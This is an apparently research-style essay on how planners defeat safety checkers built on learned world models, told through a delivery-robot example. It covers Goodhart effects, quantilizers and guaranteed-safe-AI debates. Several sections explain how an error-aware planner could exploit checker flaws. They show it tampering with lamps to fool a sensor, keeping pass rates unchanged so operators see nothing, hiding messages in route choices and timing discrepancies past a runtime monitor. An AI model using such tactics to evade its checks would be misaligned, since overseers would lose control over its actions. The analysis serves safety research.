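The delivery robot's brakes illustrate model insufficiency. Suppose the robot needs 0.2v + 0.25v² metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. The engineers test speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second and fit a straight line, 0.7v − 0.23, which is accurate to within about 4 centimetres in that range. At 3 metres per second, the robot needs 2.85 metres, but the line gives 1.87. If the simulator predicts that the robot will stop half a metre short of a pedestrian at that speed, the robot will hit them.

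A bend can cause a change of regime. On a bend with a radius of 2 metres, tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.5 grip up to about 3.1 metres per second and slide above that. A simulator with a perfect formula for gripping tyres is accurate at 3.0 metres per second but badly wrong at 3.3 metres per second.

These faults need different tests. Precise measurements at low speeds would show that the stopping distance follows a curve, so the engineers could correct the formula before anyone drove fast, but no measurement below 3.1 metres per second would reveal the slide. Instruments can change regime too. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low beyond their design tolerance. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) criticizes the common assumption that an environment follows a single unchanging causal rule, and proposes a world model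 made of several causal graphs, each applying in its own set of states.

Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026), in *ATLAS*, provide some evidence that planners fail more often farther from the training data. In one of their tasks, an agent must move between two rooms through a narrow opening. They ranked episodes by how far an expert's path lay from the training states. An existing planner reached the goal in 74.8% of the more familiar half and 41.2% of the less familiar half. Unfamiliar episodes may also be harder for other reasons, so extremal error may not explain the whole gap.

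They also found that a learned model can register unfamiliarity in its image encoder but lose that information in the representation used to rank plans. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, they measured how often a failed episode ranked as less familiar than a successful one, where chance would give 0.5. The result was 0.76 using the encoder's features, but 0.44 using the final representation, in which the planner compares outcomes with the goal.

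### Small errors over a long plan

A plan made of ordinary actions can also leave the region where the model holds. Most models predict many steps by taking their own output as the next input, so an error at one step shifts the starting point of the next. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error after many steps in terms of the error in one step, and *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) gives a short proof of a similar bound.

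Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step. Let L be the largest factor by which the real dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step. If the prediction is already off by e, the dynamics can turn this into at most Le, and the model adds at most ε. Starting from a correct state, the error after h steps is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}).$$

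With an error of 1 centimetre per step and a plan of 50 steps, the bound is 10 centimetres for L = 0.9, 50 centimetres for L = 1 and 11.6 metres for L = 1.1. For L = 1.1, the bound exceeds the robot's half-metre margin after 19 steps. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), L is normally above 1 in chaotic systems and in manipulation that involves a lot of physical contact. The paper's method trains a model to predict the distant outcome directly, which avoids the repeated amplification. The paper acknowledges that the difficulty then lies in learning the direct relation between a plan and its outcome, which can become harder as the plan gets longer.

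These figures are upper bounds, and in a randomly chosen plan many of the errors would cancel. A planner that looks for favourable predictions instead selects plans in which the errors add up. The bound assumes that the one-step error stays within ε in every state the prediction passes through. Once accumulated error has carried the prediction away from the training data, the one-step error may exceed ε.

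Frequent replanning keeps h small. If the robot checks only five steps at a time, the bound for L = 1.1 is 6 centimetres. But a five-step check can pass a move that leads into a dead end six steps later.

### A geometric account

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why optimizing a proxy reward often raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The points for all policies fill a convex shape with flat sides, and its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and policies further in that direction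 earn more.

In a two-dimensional example, the proxy reward might point due east and the true reward 60 degrees north of east. A planner that improves the proxy as fast as possible starts inside the shape and moves east. Each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. When the planner reaches a wall, it can improve the proxy only by sliding along the wall, 60 degrees south of east. Each further unit adds 0.5 to the proxy and subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. If the true reward had pointed only 20 degrees north of east, it would have kept rising slowly along the wall.

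Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along such a path. Each later wall is therefore closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely. They tested this in small simulated environments such as grids and trees, with proxies at various angles from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. The true reward can also keep rising to the end, so a wrong proxy doesn't always cause harm.

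Their stopping rule uses an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Suppose the next stretch of the path raises the proxy at a fraction g of its fastest possible rate. That stretch makes an angle of arccos g with the proxy, and the true reward may lie up to θ away on the other side. If the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees, some possible true reward falls along this stretch. This happens when

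$$g < \sin\theta,$$

and the rule stops there. In the example, sin 60° is 0.87 and g along the wall is 0.5, so the planner stops when it reaches the wall.

The guarantee depends on θ. If the real angle is larger, the planner may do as much harm as it would without the rule. The proof that the stopping point is the best in the worst case also requires the proxy's gains to diminish along the path. If they don't, the rule still prevents the fall but stops at a worse point. In large environments, developers would have to estimate the coordinates from sample runs, which may be resource-intensive and noisy. The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.

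Karwowski and colleagues assume that the planner predicts the effects of its actions correctly and is wrong only about their value. Their rule can therefore help when a specification is wrong about how harmful an outcome is. When the checking model mispredicts the outcome, the policy's computed coordinates are wrong and the guarantee no longer applies.

A gate adds another boundary to the set of allowed plans if it limits an expected total, such as the predicted number of close passes per day. A planner that keeps increasing its payoff reaches this boundary and then moves along it, with predicted safety exactly at the threshold. Unless predicted and true safety increase in the same direction, true safety can fall as the planner moves along the boundary, while the gate still passes every plan.

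### How far the candidates travel

More search can increase extremal error, depending on where the extra candidates lie. Fang and colleagues prove that the plan their method selects falls short of the best candidate by at most twice the largest prediction error among the candidates, plus terms for distortions in how the model measures distance. The factor of two arises because the model may underrate the best plan and overrate the chosen one. Adding candidates that the model predicts well leaves this bound unchanged, but a single badly predicted one can raise it.

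In the braking example, suppose a blind planner proposes speeds with a mean of 1 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.25. The fastest of a thousand proposals averages about 1.8 metres per second, and at that speed the simulator underestimates the stopping distance by 14 centimetres. The fastest of a million averages about 2.2, and the error there is 35 centimetres. If the operator caps speeds at 1.5, the error stays within about 4 centimetres for any number of proposals. A feedback search that starts at 1 metre per second and adds 0.1 whenever a route passes can reach 3 after 20 steps, and the error at that speed is 98 centimetres.

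None of these planners includes a model of where the simulator is wrong. The feedback search moves toward faster routes because they score better on its own objective and still pass the check. Distance from the data is therefore a better measure of extremal risk than the number of candidates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't replace this distance, because it compares the planner's choices with the planner's own starting distribution, which may be far from the checker's training data.

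### Plans that change the evidence

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of intervention that produce causal Goodhart, which differ in where the action takes place.

On the campus, the robots might use a covered passage with motion-activated lamps. The simulator has no camera there, so it uses a light sensor to infer whether people are present, since darkness suggests the passage is empty. The robots' planner can send commands to the building's control system because it has to open doors and call lifts.

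A **shared-cause intervention** changes something that affects both the measure and the goal. The building's opening hours affect both how many people use the passage and how long a timer keeps some of its lamps lit. If the planner locks the doors early, the passage becomes emptier, but the lamps become a worse guide to who is there. Suppose opening hours account for four fifths of the variance in both light and crowding, and the rest is independent noise. The correlation between light and crowding is then 0.8 when the hours vary and 0 when the planner fixes them. Locking the doors early makes the passage safer, but choosing the darkest of several passages locked at the same hour adds no further safety.

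An **intermediary intervention** changes a link in the chain from the goal to the measure. People trigger the lamps, and the lamps determine the reading. If the planner switches off the lamps, the reading falls but the people are still there, and they have to avoid a robot in the dark.

In **metric manipulation**, the action directly sets the measure. A robot that waits in front of the light sensor does this, even if the planner chose the spot only because it was close to the door.

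Manheim and Garrabrant use "causal Goodhart" only for interventions. If a planner only selects among existing situations using a mistaken causal theory, they classify the result as regressional or extremal, and *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* draws the same distinction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term more broadly. Its example is a scoring model that has learned to give long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then yields longer ones that are no better, and according to the paper, this should look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments. The narrower definition is more useful for a gate, because limits on what the planner can change prevent only the effects that depend on intervention.

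### Right about the records, wrong about the plan

A model fitted to past behaviour can predict familiar plans accurately and still be wrong about interventions. Suppose the simulator learned about the passage from records of 1,000 evenings on which nobody tampered with the lamps:

| | Passage empty | People present |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps off | 680 | 20 |
| Lamps on | 60 | 240 |

People were present on 20 of the 700 dark evenings, or 2.9%. For a robot that leaves the lamps alone, this is the correct risk when the passage is dark.

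Two causal structures fit the table equally well. People may trigger the lamps, or they may choose the passage because it is lit. If people trigger the lamps, switching the lamps off on a random evening leaves the risk at 26%, the share of all evenings with people present. If people come because of the light, switching the lamps off keeps them away, and the risk is 2.9%. More records of the same kind would make the table's numbers more precise but would not show which structure is correct.

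The planner would also choose the evening selectively. If the specification allows at most a 5% risk of meeting someone, a route through an already dark passage passes the check without any intervention, so the command affects the result only when the lamps are on. On those evenings people are present 80% of the time, but the checker predicts that the lamps will be off, assigns a risk of 2.9% and accepts the plan.

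El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a related criticism of tests on fixed datasets, which they think miss dynamics that may cause harm once an algorithm is in use. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that learning from data without accounting for its causal structure separates the proxy from the true goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, in which a common factor influences several variables; a new one they call "mirror confounding"; and a cascade adapted from earlier work. In their work on dependent errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi study the shape of the error distribution and do not model causal structure.

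### What a causal model gives the checker

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove how much causal knowledge an agent needs to cope with changes in its environment. Their agent observes part of the environment, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the environment and the decision. Local interventions can reset a variable in the environment by a fixed rule, such as "switch it off" or "add 2", and the agent knows which intervention took place. If the agent decides optimally under all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, then for almost all environments its decisions determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility.

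The proof queries the agent about mixtures of two interventions, gradually raising the share of one until the agent's best decision switches. At the switch, both decisions have the same expected utility, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough such equations determine the whole model. The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* offers a simpler intuition. To keep its utility high under disturbances, an agent must know what affects the utility directly, then what affects those factors, and so on upstream.

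Two more theorems cover imperfect agents. If an agent always comes within a small amount δ of the best possible utility, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The model's error grows in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions that are nearly optimal under every such intervention.

A checker fits this framework if its verdict is the decision and the plan is the intervention. The theorems assume that the decision doesn't affect the environment. This is reasonable here because the verdict doesn't change whether the plan would be safe. So a checker whose verdicts are nearly optimal for every local intervention must contain an approximate causal model of everything that influences safety. If the training data are not enough to determine whether people trigger the lamps, no method that learns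 from those data alone can guarantee such verdicts. Observational data are almost never enough to answer all such questions, so the developers need experiments or additional assumptions.

The theorems don't show that any particular checker contains a causal model. A checker can give good verdicts on a few dozen test interventions and still make large errors elsewhere, since the full result requires good decisions under interventions on every variable in the environment. Tests of immediate outcomes are even weaker evidence, because *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent can be optimal over a single step without having learned how its actions change the state of the world.

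The original theorems assume that decisions leave the environment unchanged, so they do not cover most planners. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose route affects the traffic and the behaviour of other drivers. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose decisions affect their environment. A planner that adapts to a wide enough range of changes therefore has causal knowledge of its own, which may be better than the checker's. This knowledge is about the world and does not by itself include where the checker errs.

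Current learned world models often lack causal structure. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) observes that their internal variables predict well but correspond only weakly to causal factors, and adds a module that organizes these variables into a causal graph. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents a change in the environment as an intervention on a causal model, so a planner can evaluate how a policy would perform under a specified change before it happens.

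### Which interventions the search can reach

Causal error grows with search strength only if the search can reach an intervention that breaks the checker's inference. A planner that can only choose routes will never switch off the lamps, even if it generates a billion candidates. If one random plan in a thousand includes the command to switch them off, a blind planner will probably generate such a plan within a few thousand attempts. On an evening when the lamps are on, the gate rejects every plan that uses the passage without this command, so every accepted plan through the passage includes it. A search that uses the gate's feedback finds such a plan sooner, because it keeps any change that turns a rejection into a pass.

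This can happen even if the planner has no representation of the checker's error. The command might come from a routine for saving electricity. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) uses a deliberately simple problem to examine whether off-the-shelf learning algorithms can handle an interesting causal structure. Karwowski and colleagues cite it as an example of how such systems can be susceptible to Goodhart's law.

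Limiting the number of candidates is therefore an unreliable defence, since one candidate with the wrong command is enough to defeat it. Removing the planner's access to the lamps works however strong the search is. If the robots need that access for other reasons, the checker can use the light reading from before the command to estimate whether people are present. In this example, the estimated risk is then 80%, and the checker rejects the plan.

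## Theory: what changes when the planner knows where the checker errs

A planner that has information about the checker's mistakes does not need to search for them. In the covered passage, a blind planner might try a few thousand plans before one included the command to switch off the lamps. A planner that already represents the simulator's mistake about dark passages can include that command in its first plan.

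### Four conditions

The main form of adversarial Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is adversarial misalignment, in which an agent selects states knowing that the regulator will later select among them by the metric. For a planner to exploit a gate deliberately, four conditions must hold:

- The planner has a goal that false acceptance serves.
- It has the information that a check will take place.
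- It represents where the checking model errs.
- It can construct plans that land there.

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition includes only the differing goal and the knowledge of the check. The other two conditions distinguish error-aware planning from ordinary search.

A planner can benefit from false acceptance without having a hostile goal. One that optimizes only for speed benefits whenever unsafe routes are faster, while one whose objective also counts injuries does not. Knowing that a check will take place matters because otherwise the planner would propose the fastest route of all, which the gate would probably reject. A planner can also reach the error indirectly. It cannot make it rain, but if the simulator does not model wet ground and the planner chooses the departure time, it can wait for a wet day.

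### How the regulator's selection serves the agent

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the effect with two metrics. Let $G_R$ be the regulator's goal, $G_A$ the agent's goal and X the error in the regulator's metric. The regulator selects on $M_R$. The agent knows this and selects beforehand on a metric of its own, $M_A$:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

The product is large when $G_A$ and X are both strongly positive or both strongly negative. On its own, a large product doesn't show whether a state is good for the agent, because half of the states with a large product are bad for the agent. But the regulator later selects for positive X, which removes the states where both are negative and leaves the ones the agent prefers.

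Suppose half of the delivery robot's routes are safe ($G_R = 1$) and half unsafe (−1), and half are fast ($G_A = 1$) and half slow (−1). The checker error X is 0 for half of the routes, +2 for a quarter and −2 for a quarter, and all three quantities are independent. The gate passes a route if $M_R$ is at least 1, so it makes a mistake only when X is not 0. The planner can submit routes at random or submit only those with $M_A = 2$, which are the fast routes the checker overrates and the slow routes it underrates.

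| | Random routes | Routes with $M_A = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast routes among those submitted | 50% | 50% |
| Submitted routes that pass | 50% | 50% |
| Fast routes among those that pass | 50% | 100% |
| Unsafe routes among those that pass | 25% | 50% |

Once the planner has selected its routes, the gate no longer gives any protection, because accepted routes are unsafe as often as routes in general. An operator monitoring the pass rate and the mix of submitted routes would see no change in either. A planner with the same knowledge could also leave out the slow routes and get every proposal accepted, but the mix would then show its preference for speed.

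In this example, the correlation between $G_A$ and $M_A$ is 0 over all routes and 0.71 over the routes that pass the gate. Manheim and Garrabrant state that the correlation is zero for a normally distributed X with any mean, but this result requires a mean of 0. If $G_A$ and X are independent, the covariance of $G_A$ and $M_A$ is the mean of X multiplied by the variance of $G_A$. When the checker overestimates safety on average, the agent's metric is therefore positively correlated with its goal even before the regulator selects any routes.

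### The agent works through the other three effects

An adversarial planner exploits the same kinds of error as the other three Goodhart effects, but its knowledge lets it reach them more directly. To worsen regressional Goodhart, it needs to know only where the checker is noisy, not in which direction the checker errs. Suppose true values have variance 1 and the checker's errors usually have variance 1 too. A plan that scores 3 is then worth 1.5 on average. If the planner submits only routes from a badly mapped district, where the error variance is 4, a plan that scores 3 is worth 0.6 on average. In the braking example of extremal Goodhart, the feedback search took 20 steps to reach a speed at which the braking formula is badly wrong, but a planner that knows where the formula fails can propose that speed immediately. The command to switch off the lamps is an example of the causal effect.

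Operators can also create the motive by rewarding the planner for passing the gate. Manheim and Garrabrant describe "cobra effects", named after a story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Formally, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's original goal. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator did not observe, or that never varied in the regulator's data, and changes that cause. The lamp command fits this description because nobody had tampered with the lamps on any of the 1,000 evenings in the simulator's records.

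Correcting an error removes it for every kind of planner, because the errors are the same for all of them. But which errors are worth correcting first depends on the planner. With a blind planner, an error matters in proportion to how often random plans hit it, whereas an error-aware planner can make a very rare error as dangerous as a common one.

### Knowledge as a substitute for search

Dalrymple and colleagues mention redundancy as a standard technique for making errors rare. If two components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Suppose the robot's operator runs two simulators, each of which wrongly passes one random plan in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both wrongly pass one random plan in a million.

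A blind planner needs about a million candidates on average to find such a plan. By the formula for repeated attempts, its chance of success is 63% after a million candidates and 95% after three million. A planner that represents both errors needs one candidate. The two simulators' errors are independent across random plans, but this offers no protection when the planner picks from the plans that both simulators misjudge.

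The more a planner knows about where the checker errs, the less it has to search to find an unsafe plan that passes. Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations is unsafe but passes the checker. Each choice in that combination that the planner already knows halves the number of combinations left to search.

| Planner | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Tries random combinations | about 1,050,000 on average |
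| Tries each combination once, learning only whether it passes | about 524,000 on average |
| Receives a score that rises with each correct choice | at most 21 |
| Knows 10 of the 20 choices and tries the rest once each | about 500 on average |
| Knows all 20 choices | 1 |

The 21 checks in the third row cover a starting plan and a change to each choice in turn. If an operator returns only a verdict instead of a score, feedback search therefore becomes about 25,000 times slower in this example, but the change has no effect on the planner in the last row.

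A limit on the number of submissions has a similar weakness. With 100 submissions a day, a blind planner has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the one-in-a-million error each day. If the planner's guesses about the errors are right one time in ten, its chance rises above 99.99%. The limit also doesn't count searches done elsewhere. A planner with its own copy of the simulator could test a million routes in private and submit only the one that exploits the error.

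Restrictions on the plans themselves work better when the planner knows where the checker errs. A cap on the robot's speed, for example, keeps the error in the braking formula small however much the planner knows about it. A limit on distance from a starting distribution may also work, because always choosing a plan that has a one-in-a-million probability under that distribution gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 13.8 nats, whether the planner found the plan by luck or by knowledge. The limit restrains the planner only if somebody else chooses the starting distribution.

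### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor turned this idea into a design called a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which presents the design as a response to systems that maximize a goal that leaves out something their operators care about. For example, the goal of maximizing stock market winnings leaves out whether the system causes a crash.

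Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the proof of Taylor's guarantee. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Choosing from the top fraction q can raise the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

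$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

Suppose one in 100,000 of the routes taken by human couriers leads to a collision. A planner that picks at random from the fastest 1% of those routes causes a collision at most once in 1,000 trips, but one that always takes the fastest route might cause a collision on every trip.

The guarantee depends on harm never being negative. If some actions also have hidden benefits, these can offset severe harms in the base distribution's average, and the ranking might then select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones. Carey shows that hidden benefits of up to c weaken the guarantee by as much as c(1 − q)/q. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution carries a guarantee. The bound also covers only a single choice. A planner that quantilizes each step separately can multiply the harm by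 1/q at every step, or by 100,000 over five steps with q = 0.1, so it should quantilize whole plans instead.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and a misleading proxy goal. In one, a hopping robot received its proxy reward for leaning forward, while its true performance depended on how far it moved and how long it stayed up. Systems trained only on the proxy did badly by the true measure in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. However, a quantilizer clearly outperformed plain imitation only in the hopping task, when it imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. In pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Even there, the theorem did not strictly cover them, because they had to approximate the base distribution from samples. Carey also notes that researchers working on planning with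 learned world models independently arrived at quantilization in 2017, ranking behaviour by its predicted performance.

The bound holds however the quantilizer ranks the actions. Even if an error-aware planner ranked the plans that exploit the simulator first, expected harm would be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A quantilizer therefore limits the damage that such a planner can do by ranking other people's proposals.

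Quantilization, which picks at random from the top-ranked fraction q of a base distribution of plans, provides little protection if the planner writes the proposals. The chance of picking a plan that exploits the simulator is at most the share of such plans in the base distribution divided by q. If that share is one in a million in a trusted base distribution and q is one in a thousand, the chance is at most one in a thousand. If an error-aware planner supplies the base distribution instead, and one in ten of its plans exploits the simulator, the formula gives a limit of 100, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. All of the top-ranked plans may then be exploits. Even with q = 1, which ignores the ranking, the chance of picking an exploit is still one in ten.

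A base distribution that is both trustworthy and useful is hard to obtain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that nobody knows how to write one down, and considers training a generative model on records of human actions instead. Such a model rarely produces better plans than capable people do. Developers can ask it for more capable plans or lower q, but the essay warns that the model may then produce what a deceptive AI would write while posing as a capable and well-meaning biologist. The gain is also small for the number of samples required, since picking the best of a thousand provides only about ten bits of selection. A commenter on the essay thought this statistical trade-off mattered less than the risk that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with.

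### A model that allows for everything

A checking model can be wrong in detail and still leave an informed planner nothing to exploit. For a plan r, let R(r) be the set of outcomes that the plan can really have, S(r) the set that the model allows for, and A the set of outcomes that the specification accepts. The model is a sound over-approximation if S(r) contains R(r) for every plan. A gate that passes a plan only if all of S(r) is acceptable then guarantees that

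$$R(r) \subseteq S(r) \subseteq A.$$

The argument does not depend on how the planner found the plan. For the robot, a sound model predicts a range of distances to the nearest person, and the gate uses the lowest value. The checker error M(r) − G(r) is then never positive, so no route can pass because of an overestimate. Knowing that the model handles glass doors badly does not help the planner if the predicted range for a lobby is zero to two metres, because the gate uses zero.

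None of the four Goodhart effects can then produce a plan that violates the specification unless soundness fails for some plan, though soundness does not correct a faulty specification. Selection for noise still favours routes whose distances the model underestimates least, but not routes whose distances it overestimates. Beyond the tested speeds, a sound model must predict a range that includes the real stopping distance. It must also account for how the planner's commands affect lamps and sensors.

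Being 99% sure of a model can mean two things. An operator may believe with 99% confidence that the model is sound for every plan. The chance that any falsely accepted plan exists is then at most 1%, and the planner can't raise it by searching more or knowing more. Or the operator may have tested the model and found it sound for 99% of plans, in which case an error-aware planner can choose all its plans from the remaining 1%.

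Specifications often permit a small risk, and a planner can use all of it even when the model is sound. If the gate accepts any plan with at most a 1% chance of a violation, a planner that always chooses plans at the limit has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 independent plans.

Soundness also causes false rejections. If the simulator never overestimates a distance by more than 30 centimetres, the operator can make it sound by subtracting 30 centimetres from every prediction. The gate then rejects every route whose original prediction was below 80 centimetres, including many safe ones. If the errors have no upper limit, subtracting a fixed amount cannot make the simulator sound.

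### Can anyone build such a model?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that its proofs concern only simplified and uncertain representations of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), a defence by one of the proposal's co-authors, agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but answers that the model needs to be accurate, not exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For the same reason, it does not need complete data about the starting conditions.

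Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating people this way. The model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the plan against all of them. How useful this is depends on the size of the set. Suppose the robot's model allows every pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the check looks one second ahead. Someone 2.4 metres away could come within 40 centimetres of it even if the robot stood still, so no plan would pass. The operator would have to restrict what the model allows people to do, and each restriction is an assumption that might be false.

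Ammann gives an example from biology of a more informative over-approximation. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and pass the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This would avoid simulating a whole body, but it would reject some useful gene therapies. It would be sound only if the check covered every way into a cell. Ammann says the complete system she has in mind, which would also produce antibodies, is beyond current capabilities.

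Dalrymple and colleagues address extremal errors by adding a clause to the specification that forbids any plan from moving the system outside the domain where the underlying theory is accurate. They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if sufficiently accurate world models were possible. This argument supports the existence of such a model, but the planner might have it when the operator does not, which makes error-aware planning dangerous.

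Ammann's limits on the proposal's scope partly reflect this problem. She considers it suitable for well-understood domains without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. She also restricts it to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A planner with better physics than the checking model could know of real outcomes that the model excludes. She also opposes fully automating the construction of world models, because a mistaken or scheming AI could introduce errors. Instead, she would have narrow AI tools assist human experts, who could still audit the result.

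### Smuggled effects

A plan can satisfy the specification and still carry something harmful that nobody thought to check for, such as a message hidden in the choice among equally good routes. If a thousand routes pass, a free choice among them can convey about ten bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, the operator could instead limit how much information the choice can carry.

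The robot's operator might ask for the shortest route that passes, with a fixed rule for ties. This removes the planner's freedom to choose but does not correct the simulator. If the simulator treats glass doors as open space, the shortest passing route may go through a lobby, and even an honest planner would have to propose it to satisfy the proof of uniqueness. Limiting information therefore adds to soundness but cannot replace it.

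One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anybody could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message below a certain number of bits, and limiting how often they may use the system accordingly, although nobody knows the right number. The same commenter noted that an AI could also convey information through its response time or energy use.

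### Monitoring the plan as it runs

Ammann supplements the model with a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a more conservative way of operating if the two differ. Her example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulator that approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation had no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when real data departed from it.

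She also describes a design in which a simple backup controller stands by while an advanced one operates. The verifier has to show only that the system will stay in states from which the backup can recover for at least the next two steps, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. This shortens the predictions and so reduces the errors that build up over a long plan.

A commenter who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal approved of monitoring but thought it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. The commenter called the claim that sound and informative over-approximations are feasible "risible" and described the whole programme as vaporware. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a proposal less than a year old, but conceded that it had no compelling demonstrations yet.

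A guarantee that depends on a model gives operators a reason to test the model while the system runs, so the complaint about monitoring is too strong. But a monitor helps only if the discrepancy between the model and the world appears while recovery is still possible. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 86 centimetres to stop, so detecting a glass door at half a metre is too late. A planner that represents both the simulator's errors and the monitor's could select plans whose discrepancies appear late. Checking recoverability in advance would prevent this only if the model used for that check were sound.

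### Is "adversarial" a separate category?

An adversary works through the other three effects, which has led to criticism of the taxonomy. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is very broad and that its definition refers to agents, while the definitions of regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical. This mixture makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap and that together they cover every case.

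The essay's author later accepted the mixed definitions as probably the best anyone could do, and kept the adversarial category but proposed dividing it. One type of failure occurs when a reward has its maximum in the wrong place. Another occurs when the maximum is right but the incentives on the way there are wrong. For example, one reward function led a simulated agent to leave the room at once because staying risked further penalties. The author also considered a category for agents that corrupt the information their principal relies on.

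Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had described the adversarial case as less clear than the others. In later work he had concluded that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, the overlap between the categories is harmless for a gate, as long as an investigator asks both what the error was and how the planner reached it. Engineers need the first answer to know what to repair in the simulator, and the second to know whether limiting search will help in the meantime.

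The same essay casts doubt on whether regressional Goodhart belongs in the taxonomy. Height predicts basketball ability imperfectly, so choosing the tallest person will not produce the best player, but selecting on height does not make it a worse measure. This fairly describes independent normal errors, where harder selection keeps improving the chosen plan, but not heavy-tailed errors, where strong selection can destroy the measure's value even without the other Goodhart effects.

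### Does a safety check have to withstand an adversary?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a check on an AI's plans needs to withstand an adversary. Sceptics argue that a planner that tries to defeat its own safety check is already unsafe, so the mistake was building it. In their view, a well-trained planner would try to deliver parcels, not to get a high score from the checker, so it would have no reason to look for the checker's flaws. Sceptics also point out that a search can be large and still include only ordinary candidates. Someone who generates 10,000 images with a model trained on faces and keeps the five that a face classifier rates highest should expect to get faces.

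Their opponents reply that a planner can reach a flaw without aiming at it. Any process that compares many plans by their scores favours plans whose scores are wrongly high, and new surroundings after training can expose flaws that the planner never encountered. Choosing the best of 10,000 candidates is also only about 13 bits of selection, so results from it are weak evidence about a much stronger search.

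Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different planners in mind. The sceptics deny that the planner has a goal it could advance by getting a bad plan accepted, while their opponents mostly describe feedback search, which requires no knowledge of the checker's errors. If the sceptics are right about a particular planner, its operator could use a checker with known flaws and test that checker against searches as strong as the planner's own. Dalrymple and colleagues distrust such tests because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day.

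Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, took the strongest position in a comment on Ammann's essay. He expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every vulnerability, and concludes that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is probably unsafe. He offered no evidence that AI systems would find every flaw. Even so, a gate that has to work for any planner, including an uninterpretable one, must work even when the planner's goal is harmful. Operators who want to assume the goal is harmless need separate evidence. The gate's records may not provide it, since in the two-metric example the exploiting planner passed exactly as often as one that submitted routes at random.

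## Experiments: planners that search longer against a learned world model

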